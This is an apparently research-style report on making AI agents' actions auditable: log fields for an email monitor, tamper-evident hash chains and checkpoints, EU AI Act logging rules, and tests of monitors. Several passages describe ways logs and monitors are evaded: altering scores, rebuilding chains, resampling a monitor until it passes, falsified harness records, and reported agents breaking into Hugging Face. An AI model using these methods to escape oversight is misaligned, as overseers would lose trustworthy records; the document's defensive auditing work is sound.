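Nian and colleagues call an execution auditable when seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds specific to the deployment. The other three (ADL, ACD and VC) describe how slow or laborious the audit will be. They do not say where to set the thresholds, and they acknowledge that they have not formally proved that five dimensions are enough. They also compared existing tools and frameworks, based on their own reading of what each paper specifies, and found that none covered all five dimensions. Integrity and lifecycle coverage were the most neglected.

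Some of the conventions favour a careless firm. SPDR is 1 if a firm has no policies, and ACR is 1 if no action counts as in scope. A reviewer should therefore read the lists of policies and in-scope actions before the scores. ACR also requires the true number of in-scope actions. A log with gaps can't supply that number, so it has to come from another system, such as the mail gateway.

### One missing field can defeat any number of entries

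Nian and colleagues prove that the verdict on a machine-checkable policy is undecidable if a field required to decide it is missing from every log entry that could help. The proof takes one step, since a decision requires each of the necessary fields to appear somewhere in those entries. The researchers concede that the result isn't deep, but it has large practical consequences.

Suppose a policy requires the harness to hold every email whose score exceeds the threshold in force, but the log records only scores and outcomes. An engineer raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 for a few days to clear a backlog. A reviewer later finds that an email with a score of 0.85 was sent. The email complied with the policy only if it was sent while the threshold was 0.9, and the log doesn't show when that was. More entries of the same kind wouldn't resolve the question, but recording the threshold in each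 entry would, and it would add only a few bytes per entry.

The threshold doesn't need to be in every entry, because the proposition applies to the fields in all the relevant entries taken together. A complete, dated log of configuration changes would work just as well.

The proposition applies only when a field is absent from every entry. If one email's entry includes the threshold and 9,999 others don't, the proposition doesn't apply, but the reviewer still can't check those 9,999 emails.

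It also assumes that a decision needs all the fields, which isn't always true of compound rules. For example, if the rule is "the recipient is on the approved list and the score is at most 0.8", an unapproved recipient proves a violation even if the score is missing, but under the proposition the rule would be undecidable. A firm can avoid this problem by splitting compound rules into their parts.

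To design the log, the firm can list the fields that each policy requires and record every field that appears on any of the lists. If it later adds a policy, it should repeat this process, because old entries won't contain the new fields.

Investigators can sometimes reconstruct things that a log omitted. Nian and colleagues describe a method, partly their own, that plants faint statistical signals in the text each agent generates. Someone with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (the short chunks of text that models process). In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, its attribution rate was about 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. The method could help establish which agent wrote an email, but it could not recover a missing threshold or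 score.

### What an entry about the monitor needs

Each log entry has to let a reviewer repeat the monitor's decision and see how the harness and the staff responded. In the invented sample record below, an employee has asked the document agent to send a lease to a tenant's solicitor, and the monitor is a second language model.

| Field | Sample value | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | tx-58, attempt 1 | Matching this record with the agent's and gateway's logs |
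| Requester and session | Alvarez, session 4471 | Tracing responsibility |
| Recipient | Address of the tenant's solicitor | Checking rules about who may receive what |
| Start and end of scoring | 14 April 2026, 10:31:07 to 10:31:09 | Checking that the score preceded delivery |
| Monitor version | Email monitor 3, with the model identifier the provider returned | Rerunning the same monitor |
| Prompt | Instructions 12, with their hash | Finding the exact instructions |
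| Threshold | 0.80 | Checking that the verdict follows from the score |
| Exact input | Email, pages 1–20 of a 34-page attachment and the last 14 turns of the transcript, with a hash and a link to the stored copy | Establishing what the monitor read |
| Score and verdict | 0.86, hold | Comparing the monitor's judgement with the right answer |
| Timeouts and errors | None; time limit 5 seconds | Telling a low score from a missing one |
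| Resulting action | Email entered the review queue at 10:31:09 | Checking that the harness obeyed the verdict |
| Human override | Okafor released it at 10:44:31, giving the reason "tenant's new solicitor" | Finding out who overruled the monitor, and why |
| Delivery | Gateway entry 20931, 10:44:33, with the hash of the delivered email | Confirming what left the firm |

The monitor's input needs to be recorded with particular care because the monitor may not have received everything that left the firm. In this record, the harness passed on only the first 20 pages of the attachment, perhaps because the full file exceeded a length limit. If page 31 contains another tenant's bank details, the monitor could not have caught them. If the log stored only the delivered email, this would look like an error in the monitor's judgement, when the harness had left that page out of the input.

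The version fields help auditors detect unannounced changes. *AI System Observability*, a control published by FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, lists silent drift as a threat. A model provider may retrain a model or change its prompts and default settings without notice, so that the same input produces a different result. The provider's identifier reveals such a change only if the provider updates the identifier too. The firm's own engineers can also cause drift, since adding one sentence to the monitor's prompt can change how it behaves.

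The log needs a separate field for errors. If the monitor doesn't answer within five seconds, the harness might record a score of 0 because the next piece of software expects a number. The email would then look like the safest of the day, and a month of overload could be mistaken for a month of unusually harmless mail. It's better to leave the score blank, record the timeout as an error, and use the field for the resulting action to record whether the harness held the email or sent it anyway.

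Okafor released the email about 13 minutes after the monitor's verdict. The harness should log the release as a new entry with the same call identifier instead of editing the earlier one, so the table combines several entries. The log should also record when a person stops an email that the monitor passed, and when a held email expires because nobody opened the queue. A release shows only that someone decided to send the email, which may still have been harmful, so a firm should not count every release as a false alarm.

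### Separating "did not happen" from "went unrecorded"

If the log shows no human review for an email, nobody may have reviewed it, or the harness may have failed to record the review. Nian and colleagues point out that LPC can't distinguish these cases. They suggest that doing so may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, and leave it as an open problem.

The harness writes a phase-entry marker in the log just before a phase begins, and a phase-exit marker with the outcome when the phase ends. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a similar design for logging an agent's actions. A wrapper around a function writes one entry before the function runs and another when it finishes or fails. Developers attach the wrapper to each function that matters, so they don't have to write logging code inside each one.

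Yu's short code example also shows how easily a log can omit fields. The entry written before an action records the time, session, function name and phase, but not the function's arguments. The error entry sets only the name, phase and error details, leaving the other fields at their default values. If the agent were sending two emails and one failed, a reviewer couldn't tell which. Including the same call identifier in both entries solves this. The code is only a sketch, and Yu's list of requirements does include logging tool-call parameters.

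If the log contains both markers, the reviewer knows that the scoring phase ran and how it ended. If it contains only the entry marker, scoring began, but either it never finished or the exit marker wasn't saved. The entry marker must reach storage before the phase starts, because otherwise a crash during scoring could leave neither marker in the log.

If neither marker is there, the original ambiguity returns, so the harness also has to write an entry whenever it skips a phase, such as "human review not required, score 0.12". The firm can then set a list of phases for every email, require either a pair of markers or a skip entry for each one, and treat anything else as a gap in the log. Numbering the entries consecutively also helps, because a jump from 118 to 120 shows that one is missing. These measures help detect gaps caused by crashes and careless programming, but someone who altered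 the harness to hide an email could make it leave out that email's markers and renumber the remaining entries.

### A worked example with forty emails

Suppose the mail gateway shows that the agent sent 40 external emails in one day, but the harness's log has entries for only 36 of them. ACR is 36/40, or 0.9, because four emails are missing from the log. ACR does not measure compliance. If all 36 logged emails met a certain rule, the true compliance rate is between 90% and 100%. The reviewer should also check when the missing emails were sent. If they were scattered across the day, the cause might be an occasional software fault, but if all four were sent in the same minute, the harness might stop logging under load.

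The firm requires eight fields for each email: time, recipient, content hash, monitor version, score, threshold, verdict and the name of anyone who released it from the queue. Every log entry lacks the threshold and the releaser's name, so each has six of the eight fields and RF is 0.75. RF covers only emails that have an entry, so it overstates how much of the day's evidence exists. The 40 emails should have produced 320 field values, but the log has 216, or 67.5%.

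RF is also an average, so very different logs can have the same RF. If half the entries had all eight fields and the other half had four, RF would again be 0.75. The reviewer could then check every policy on 18 of the 36 emails, but with the firm's actual log, the reviewer cannot check some policies on any email. A firm should therefore report how often each field appears in the log, as well as the average.

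The firm has five policies, and several of the day's emails went through the review queue.

| Policy | Fields needed | Decidable for the 36 logged emails? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes only to approved addresses | Recipient | Yes |
| No external email leaves outside office hours | Time | Yes |
| Monitor version 3 scores every external email | Monitor version, score | Yes |
| The verdict is "hold" whenever the score exceeds the threshold in force | Score, threshold, verdict | No |
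| Only a manager releases a held email | Verdict, releaser's name | No |

SPDR is 3/5, or 0.6, because the reviewer can determine whether the logged emails comply with three of the five policies. The reviewer also knows which additional field would be needed to check each of the other two. Logging the threshold from now on would raise SPDR to 0.8, but logging the four missing emails in the same format would not change it. SPDR weights all policies equally, so a firm could score 0.8 and still be unable to check the most important one.

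The example also shows that adding evidence can make a metric worse. Suppose the reviewer adds the gateway's log to the record. All 40 emails now have an entry, so ACR rises to 1. But for the four emails that were missing, the gateway supplies only three of the eight fields: time, recipient and content hash. RF becomes (36 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.375)/40, or about 0.71. The system would now fail a firm's RF threshold of 0.75, even though the reviewer has more evidence. Nian and colleagues are right that a system stays auditable if none of its metrics gets worse, but adding evidence can break that condition. ACR and RF should therefore always be reported together.

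### Storage, sampling and privacy

Storage cost isn't a good reason to omit the threshold from the log. If the firm grows until its agents take 30,000 in-scope actions a day, and each action produces 20 KB of log entries, the log will grow by 600 MB a day, or about 110 GB over six months. Keeping that much data costs a few dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices.

The estimate covers the entries but not full transcripts or attachments. Including those, at 2 MB per action, would bring the six-month total to about 11 TB. The firm can reduce this by storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash. If a session has 20 scored actions and the transcript grows by 5 KB with each one, saving the whole transcript every time takes 1,050 KB, while storing each new piece once takes 100 KB.

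Srikumar and Nguyen objected to logging every step, but they had a much heavier load in mind than this. They recommend recording less detail and monitoring more heavily where the stakes are high. They cite network security, where engineers handled heavy traffic by logging only a sample of packets, such as one in every thousand.

Sampling at that rate would ruin the firm's log as audit evidence. Only 30 of 30,000 emails would have an entry, so a reviewer looking into a client's complaint about a particular email would have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. The firm should therefore write a short entry for every in-scope action and sample only the bulky material, such as full transcripts and reasoning text.

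The firm should keep the full inputs for a random share of the emails its monitor passes, as well as for those it holds. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on what the light check flagged. If the firm took the same approach to its log and kept full inputs only for held emails, a reviewer would have no inputs for studying the leaks the monitor missed, because those are all among the passed emails. A 1% random share of passed emails would give a reviewer about 55,000 of them over six months, if the monitor passes nearly everything.

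Privacy is a harder problem than cost. A log that includes the monitor's exact input duplicates the documents the monitor is supposed to protect, and more people may have access to the copy. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in EU data protection law that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. They list possible remedies, including selective recording, redaction and controlled access, but haven't established which of these leave a record good enough for an audit. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that the log's format should specify from the start what the log contains, who can read it and how long the firm keeps it.

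For a reviewer, redacting a field has the same effect as never logging it. If the firm blacks out the recipients of the agent's emails, the reviewer can't check whether the agent wrote only to approved addresses. If the firm instead replaces each address with a consistent code, the reviewer can still count the emails sent to each one. The firm can also add a field that shows whether the address was on the approved list when the email was sent, although the reviewer then has to trust whoever filled it in.

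The monitor's input is particularly difficult to redact. A monitor may score "Dear [name], your arrears are [amount]" quite differently from the original, so rerunning it on the redacted text doesn't test the original decision. One compromise is to keep the unredacted input in a separate encrypted store that few people can read, with a shorter retention period, and to put its hash in the main log. Once the firm deletes the original, an auditor can use the hash to check whether a surviving copy is authentic, but not to recreate the text. Hashing an email address doesn't hide it well, since anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash them all and look for a match. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

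### What laws and standards ask firms to log

The EU AI Act has the most direct legal requirement, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that emails leases probably isn't one, although an agent that screens job applicants could be. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The article mostly sets out what the logs are for. They must help to identify situations where the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after the system reaches the market, and help organisations that use the system to monitor its operation.

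Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention a monitor's score, threshold or prompt.

Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep any of these logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. The condition about control matters to a firm that rents its model, because the provider may hold records that the firm never receives.

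None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, left the wording of the three articles unchanged but set new dates for them. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. A system already in use before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

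According to the regulation, one reason for the delay is that technical standards were late. Two of the relevant standards were still drafts in 2025: the international ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, and the European prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity only after the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal, so following a draft gives no such protection. The Commission's guidelines on applying the Act must also cover Articles 12 and 26, and may give more detail on what to log.

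In the meantime, firms have to interpret "events" themselves. A guide by aai-institute suggests recording inputs and outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and users' changes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events alone, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, don't satisfy the article where people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. On this view, many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody carried out, and ordinary logs record neither. No court has tested this argument, but it supports logging human overrides and skipped reviews, which the firm needs for its own policies anyway.

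FINOS comes closer to what an audit needs. Its control requires every layer of a multi-agent system to emit records of requests, model interactions, retrievals and policy decisions, which include a monitor's verdicts. Firms must keep these records searchable for as long as audits and investigations need them. But the control doesn't list the fields a decision record must contain, so a firm could comply with a log that records verdicts but omits thresholds.

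Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format that would at least show which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many firms use to collect traces from their software, has begun to provide one. Its conventions for generative AI, which were still under development in 2025, give standard names to fields such as the model requested, the model that responded and the tool called. The 2025 versions left out the text of prompts and responses unless the firm chose to include it. That default protects privacy, but it deprives reviewers of the exact input they need to repeat a monitor's decision.

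The Australian Government's technical standard for government agencies has an addendum on agentic AI, which requires agencies to continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment. It also recommends a "control tower", a central layer for overseeing all of an agency's agents, which could include audit trails and compliance reporting. Because audit trails are optional in this part of the addendum, an agency could monitor its agents diligently and still have no record that an outside reviewer could check.

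## Making the log trustworthy to someone outside the organisation

A log can hold every field a reviewer needs and still be weak evidence, because the firm's harness writes it and the firm's engineers run the database that stores it. Suppose the monitor scored an email at 0.91, the harness sent it anyway, and the client complains a week later. An engineer could change the score to 0.31 in a few seconds, and the altered entry would look like any other. Cryptography can expose such a change, but it can't show that the harness wrote an entry for every email. To check that, the reviewer needs a record that someone else wrote.

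### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

A hash, the kind of fingerprint that the mail gateway computes for each attachment, is 32 bytes long under the common SHA-256 standard, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

h(1) = H(starting value, entry 1)

h(2) = H(h(1), entry 2)

h(3) = H(h(2), entry 3)

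If the engineer changes the score in entry 2, the stored h(2) no longer matches the entry. Replacing h(2) makes h(3) wrong, because h(3) was computed from the old h(2), and so on to the end of the log. A reviewer who recomputes the chain will find the edit unless the engineer has also replaced every later hash. The engineer can do this easily, because the hash function is public and needs no secret, and a laptop can rebuild a chain of a million short entries in minutes.

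The firm can use a private key to add a digital signature to each hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder who reaches the database without the private key can't sign a rewritten chain, but the firm can, because it holds the key. Signatures therefore protect the firm against intruders more than they protect clients against the firm. However, if the firm has given out two different signed versions of the same entry, clients can use them to prove that it changed the entry.

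Someone outside the firm must hold a checkpoint to detect whether the firm has rewritten the log. A checkpoint is a copy of the latest hash, with the time and the number of entries. Suppose the firm sends one to its client every midnight. If anyone later alters an entry from before that midnight, the rebuilt chain gives a different hash at that point, and the client can see the mismatch. A checkpoint also reveals whether someone has removed entries from the end of the log. Without one, the first 90 entries of a 100-entry chain would pass every test, because they form a valid chain themselves.

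The firm can still rewrite anything it logged after the last checkpoint. With midnight checkpoints, an engineer who notices a leak at noon has twelve hours to alter the log, so hourly checkpoints are better. The firm could also keep two versions of the log and send different checkpoints to different clients. The clients would discover this only by comparing the checkpoints they had received.

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) addresses a related problem, in which an intruder might eventually take over the machine that keeps the log. The machine authenticates each entry with a new secret key, which it derives from the previous key by a one-way function, and then erases the previous key. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can derive the rest from it. An intruder who takes over at three o'clock can't forge the entries from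 two o'clock. This would help the document agent's firm if someone hijacked the agent and used it to break into the logging server, but it wouldn't stop a firm that had secretly kept the old keys from forging old entries itself.

### Merkle trees

With a plain chain, a reviewer who wants to check an entry halfway through a million-entry log against a checkpoint needs at least one hash for each of the 500,000 entries that follow, or about 16 MB. A Merkle tree reduces this to less than a kilobyte. The logging software hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. The root serves as the checkpoint.

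In a log of eight entries, the proof that entry 3 belongs to the log consists of three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The reviewer hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

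*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted the structure to growing logs. This version also provides a short proof that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries added at the end, so whoever holds the checkpoints doesn't have to reread everything. Clients also gain some privacy, because each can check the entry for its own email while seeing only hashes of everyone else's. The firm should add a random value to each entry before hashing it, because short entries are as easy to guess as email addresses.

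### Four levels of integrity

The last column below applies the integrity scale of Nian and colleagues to a firm that wants to hide something and controls its own keys and storage.

| Level | Protection | What the firm could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing reveals an edit | Change any entry |
| 1, append-only | The storage refuses to delete or reorder entries | Change the storage's settings or replace the whole log |
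| 2, hash-chained | An edit breaks every later link | Rebuild the chain from the edited entry onwards |
| 3, signed | Only the holder of the key can sign entries | Rebuild the chain and sign it again |

The scale leaves out who holds the keys and checkpoints. A signed log gets the top grade even if the key is stored on the harness's server. A hash-chained log gets a lower grade, but if the firm sends its latest hash to a client every hour, it protects that client from the firm much better. A firm that reports its grade should therefore say who holds each key and checkpoint.

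The date the protection began also matters. Nian and colleagues point out that signing a log can't certify that nobody changed it before it was signed. If the firm signs its March log on 2 April, after the client has complained, the signature protects the log only from 2 April onwards.

Few systems reach even the middle grades. Of the approaches Nian and colleagues compared, only two had any cryptographic protection for their records. Computing hashes takes too little time to explain this. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gate for agents' tool calls inside an operating system's kernel, reports that adding a hash-chained record of each decision takes 0.73 microseconds. At 30,000 actions a day, that would be about 22 milliseconds of computing time.

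### A signed log that is one email short

In Zhao's invented case about the firm's March emails, a lost approval log left one verdict undecidable. In a further stage, State E, the firm gives the reviewer an agent log with a hash chain and signatures, both of which verify. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log shows four from the same account.

The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that the harness doesn't log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a member of staff may have used the agent's account. Someone may also have removed the entry and rebuilt the chain, since nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint that would expose the change. The authorization server has no grant for the email, but this doesn't prove a violation, because the March claim covers only emails that the agent sent. Zhao's verdict on the fourth email is "undecidable"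 until another record shows who sent it. If the gateway had recorded which program submitted each email, the reviewer could probably have settled the question.

An outside checkpoint would have ruled out only later rewriting. Zhao proves that signing and checkpointing the agent's own entries can't show that they are complete. The software computes the hashes and signatures from the entries the harness writes. If the harness never logs an unapproved email, the entries, hashes, signatures and client's checkpoint are the same as if nobody had sent it. By Zhao's lemma about worlds with identical records, a sound rule therefore can't return "supported".

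The proof fails only if some record outside the harness's control would have shown the email. In State E, the gateway's log is such a record.

The LessWrong post *the agents used better integrity primitives than their…* raises this problem about the METR and Redwood reports on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It argues that neither report can prove that the set of transcripts was complete, that no entry had changed, or that the command shown in a transcript was the one that ran. This seems correct, though it gives no reason to think that any transcript was false. Hugging Face presumably also has its own server records of whatever reached it, which could confirm parts of the reports' account.

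### The Hearsay experiment

Zhao's proof shows what could go wrong in principle, and Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it on working software in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the record kept by the harness of aider, an open-source coding assistant, and made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed correct hashes of the false entries.

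The researchers also kept a second log, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. One part recorded every request the harness sent to the model and every reply. The other recorded every program the harness started and every file it changed. They then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission, and anything found only in the harness's record was an invention. The comparison found all 28 falsehoods.

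The researchers say this test was easy because they had planted the falsehoods themselves. They then altered records from five harnesses by removing, rewriting or inventing a single item, and checked each record on its own, as an auditor would have to.

| Test | False or altered records found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harness falsifies its record as it runs | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
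| Records from a second vendor's model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 under the original exemptions |
| Records from a third vendor's model, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The exemptions cover material that legitimately appears in only one of the two logs. For the second row, the researchers had to extend the list of exemptions after seeing the records, which makes the count of one false alarm look better than it should. They fixed the list before collecting the records for the third row, so that result is more reliable.

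The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and asks for one call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. The saved records from 19 of 28 unmodified runs had this gap or a similar one, even though each record looked complete.

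Careful reading was less reliable than using the second log to find alterations. Of three AI models that looked for alterations, one flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. The AI models also overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

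Dai and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by giving a model the comparison rules and asking it to insert sentences that would escape notice. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the rules checked only whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. Allowing each ledger entry to match only one item in the record fixed this, but caused two false alarms among 21 clean records from one harness.

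In another test, the harness reported a failed software test as passed, both in its record and to the model, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. In all 11 runs where a software test failed, the log of programs still showed the failure because it had stored the exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded.

The experiments were small, with coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the researchers built both the ledger and the alterations. The ledger can't show the full content of a run's last tool output, which never goes back to the model. It also depends on the operator being honest, unless someone else keeps a copy. For the third vendor's runs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly.

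The results still fit Zhao's proof closely, and they come from a different research group. Half of the 28 false records contained an invented action, which justifies dropping Zhao's assumption that the audited party never invents actions.

### Finding a second writer

A second writer is a system outside the agent's control that keeps its own record of the same actions. For the document agent's emails, the natural choice is the mail gateway, which already has to handle all outgoing email. A firm whose agent uses many tools needs something broader. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a gateway between the agents and all their tool servers. The gateway sends the agent, user, tool and arguments of each call to a policy engine, then logs the call with the engine's decision and an identifier that links it to other records.

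The second writer has to see every in-scope action. The LessWrong post uses the security concept of a reference monitor, a checking component that must be tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to verify. It says the first condition fails if the agent can replace the program that executes its tool calls, and it recommends that an executor outside the agent's reach sign each record.

The hardest condition to meet is probably that the monitor is always invoked. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that checks inside an agent's framework may miss some execution paths, and describes confining the agent's processes and network requests as a way to cover the rest. If the document agent can run code, the firm should block all the agent's outgoing connections except those through a logging gateway. Dai and colleagues did this for their third vendor's runs, and no outside connection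 succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

Once the firm has two logs, someone has to compare them entry by entry, because one omitted email and one invented email would cancel out in the totals.

| | In the gateway's log | Not in the gateway's log |
|---|---|---|
| **In the agent's log** | Compare recipient, content hash and time | The email failed to leave, took another route, or never existed |
| **Not in the agent's log** | The harness dropped the entry, the agent bypassed it, or someone else used the account | Neither log can reveal the email |

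The experiment suggests two rules for this comparison. Each delivery should match only one entry in the agent's log, because otherwise one real delivery of a lease could appear to confirm two claimed ones. The firm and the reviewer should also agree on exemptions before they see the logs, because a firm that may add exemptions later can excuse almost any mismatch. A reasonable exemption would cover emails that the agent sends just before midnight and the gateway delivers just after.

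A reviewer who distrusts the whole firm, including the team that runs the gateway, can check the log against emails held by the people who received them. Financial auditors test completeness in a similar way, by tracing outside evidence, such as confirmations from third parties, into the company's books. The reviewer could ask a few regular recipients for every email the agent sent them in March and look for each one in the log. This would find omissions, but only among emails to the people the reviewer asked.

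### What a gate adds

A second writer can also be the component that decides whether an action goes ahead, as in Aegis, the rule-based gate that Nian and colleagues cite. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports that the gate blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite covering seven categories, including malicious database commands and attempts to read sensitive files. On 500 harmless tool calls it raised six false alarms (1.2%), all on legitimate database queries containing "or" conditions that resembled an attack. In a run of 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took at most 23.1 milliseconds.

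The delay is small enough for nearly any agent, although it was measured on a local installation and a gate across a network would be slower. The 48 attacks are weaker evidence, because the researchers chose them from known techniques and Aegis matches 22 known patterns. The result is therefore a poor guide to how Aegis would handle attacks that nobody has catalogued. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. None of the seven categories resembles an agent emailing the wrong tenant's lease. False alarms could also become a burden, since a rate of 1.2% on 30,000 daily actions would produce 360 a day.

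Aegis signs each record and links it into a hash chain, which earns it the top integrity grade. But it intercepts calls from inside the agent's own program, by modifying the software libraries the agent uses to reach its model. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis doesn't defend against calls made outside those libraries, so its log can't establish that the agent took no other actions. A firm could reconcile Aegis's log with the mail gateway's, taking the arguments and decisions from Aegis and using the gateway's log to check that no emails are missing.

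### When the log is lost

If a log has disappeared, another party's copy is usually the best replacement. For the document agent, the reviewer might get delivery records from the mail gateway, grant records from the authorization server, the emails from their recipients, and the agent's text from the model provider. The firm should find out in advance how long each party keeps its records, since a provider may delete them within weeks or have agreed to store nothing.

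Sometimes only the agents' text survives. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains implicit execution tracing, which tries to prepare for this case by planting faint signals in the text. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score. The method changes these scores slightly, in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key and the preceding words. An auditor who holds the keys later measures how well each stretch of text fits each agent's pattern, and marks a boundary where the best fit changes from one agent to another.

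In the tests where the method attributed most tokens correctly, its ordering of the agents' contributions was also close to the real order, with a similarity of 0.91 to 0.95 (1 is a perfect match). But the method depends on every agent cooperating when it generates text. A firm that wanted to hide an agent's authorship could switch the signal off, and a firm that rents its model might be unable to add it.

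The technique might help with the fourth email in State E, where the reviewer can't tell whether the agent or a person wrote it. A strong match with the agent's key would suggest that the agent wrote it, but a weak match would be little evidence that a person did, because the email might be too short or someone might have rewritten it. Neither result would show whether anyone approved the email.

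### The monitor's own log

Everything said about the agent's log also applies to the monitor's. The firm writes both, and if the monitor performs badly, the firm has more reason to alter the monitor's log to hide this. Even a gateway that refuses emails without a signed score provides no evidence about the emails the monitor held back, because those never reach the gateway.

This allows a kind of cheating that the gateway can't detect. If the monitor is a language model whose scores vary between runs, the harness could submit the same email ten times, discard nine scores above the threshold and log the tenth. The gateway would receive one email with one valid score. A firm could do this without meaning to deceive anyone, for example if its software retries after any response it treats as an error.

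If the firm rents the model that does the scoring, the provider has its own record of the monitor's calls. Suppose that in one week the gateway delivers 500 of the agent's emails and the monitor's log shows 500 passes and 12 holds, while the provider's invoice shows 590 scoring calls. The gateway's deliveries match the monitor's passes, but 78 scoring calls have no entry in the monitor's log. They may be engineers' tests or retries after timeouts, and the firm should be able to say which. A reviewer could check the firm's answer against the provider's copies of the calls, if it keeps them. Those copies would also contain the instructions and text that the monitor received, so the reviewer could check whether the harness had sent it the whole attachment.

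If an engineer switches the monitor off for an hour and the gateway isn't set to refuse unscored emails, the gap in the monitor's log looks like a quiet hour. To make such gaps visible, the monitor can send the firm's client a signed checkpoint every ten minutes with a running count of emails scored, even when the count hasn't changed. Someone outside the firm can then notice a missing checkpoint the same day, and the client can later compare the counts with the number of emails the gateway delivered.

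Large AI developers are harder to check in this way, because they may run the agent, the monitor and the model behind both on their own systems. OpenAI reconciles transcripts with network logs on sensitive workloads, but it keeps both records. The owners of the outside systems that its agents contact could confirm some actions. But nobody outside the company has an ordinary business reason to record the scores of a probe that reads a model's activations, so a second record of those scores will exist only if the developer lets someone else keep one.

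## Testing the monitor on cases with known answers

A trustworthy log can show that the monitor gave an email a score of 0.12, but not whether that score was correct. To learn how often the monitor is wrong, a reviewer needs seeded cases, which are test inputs whose correct answers the tester knows from having built or labelled them. Live email is a poor substitute because leaks may be rare. If one email in 10,000 leaks something, a reviewer would have to read about three million emails to find 300 leaks.

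### Preparing the test

The firm first has to make the monitor callable on its own, as a service that takes an email, its attachment and the transcript, and returns a score and a verdict. The service should prepare the monitor's input with the same code the firm uses in daily operation. If the harness normally cuts attachments to 20 pages but the test service passes on all 34 pages of one, the monitor will catch leaks in the test that it could never catch in practice.

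Some actions may never reach the monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent in which a language model decides whether to block an action. The harness doesn't send this model calls to read-only tools or edits to files inside the user's project. A tester who called the model directly would get verdicts on these actions that the live system never produces, which is one more reason to run some of the cases through the whole system.

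The tester then freezes the monitor's version, which includes the model, its instructions, the threshold, the time limit and the code that prepares the input. The tester should record any change that has to be made midway. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had fixed Claude Code at version 2.1.206, which couldn't run Claude Opus 5 when Anthropic released it. The researchers tested the new model on version 2.1.220, left the other Claude models on the old version and published the exception. They also excluded requests that had failed before the model responded, because incompatible software had caused those failures. A tester of monitors can't always exclude failed calls. If the live harness lets an email go out whenever the monitor fails to answer, a failed call on an email containing a leak counts as a miss.

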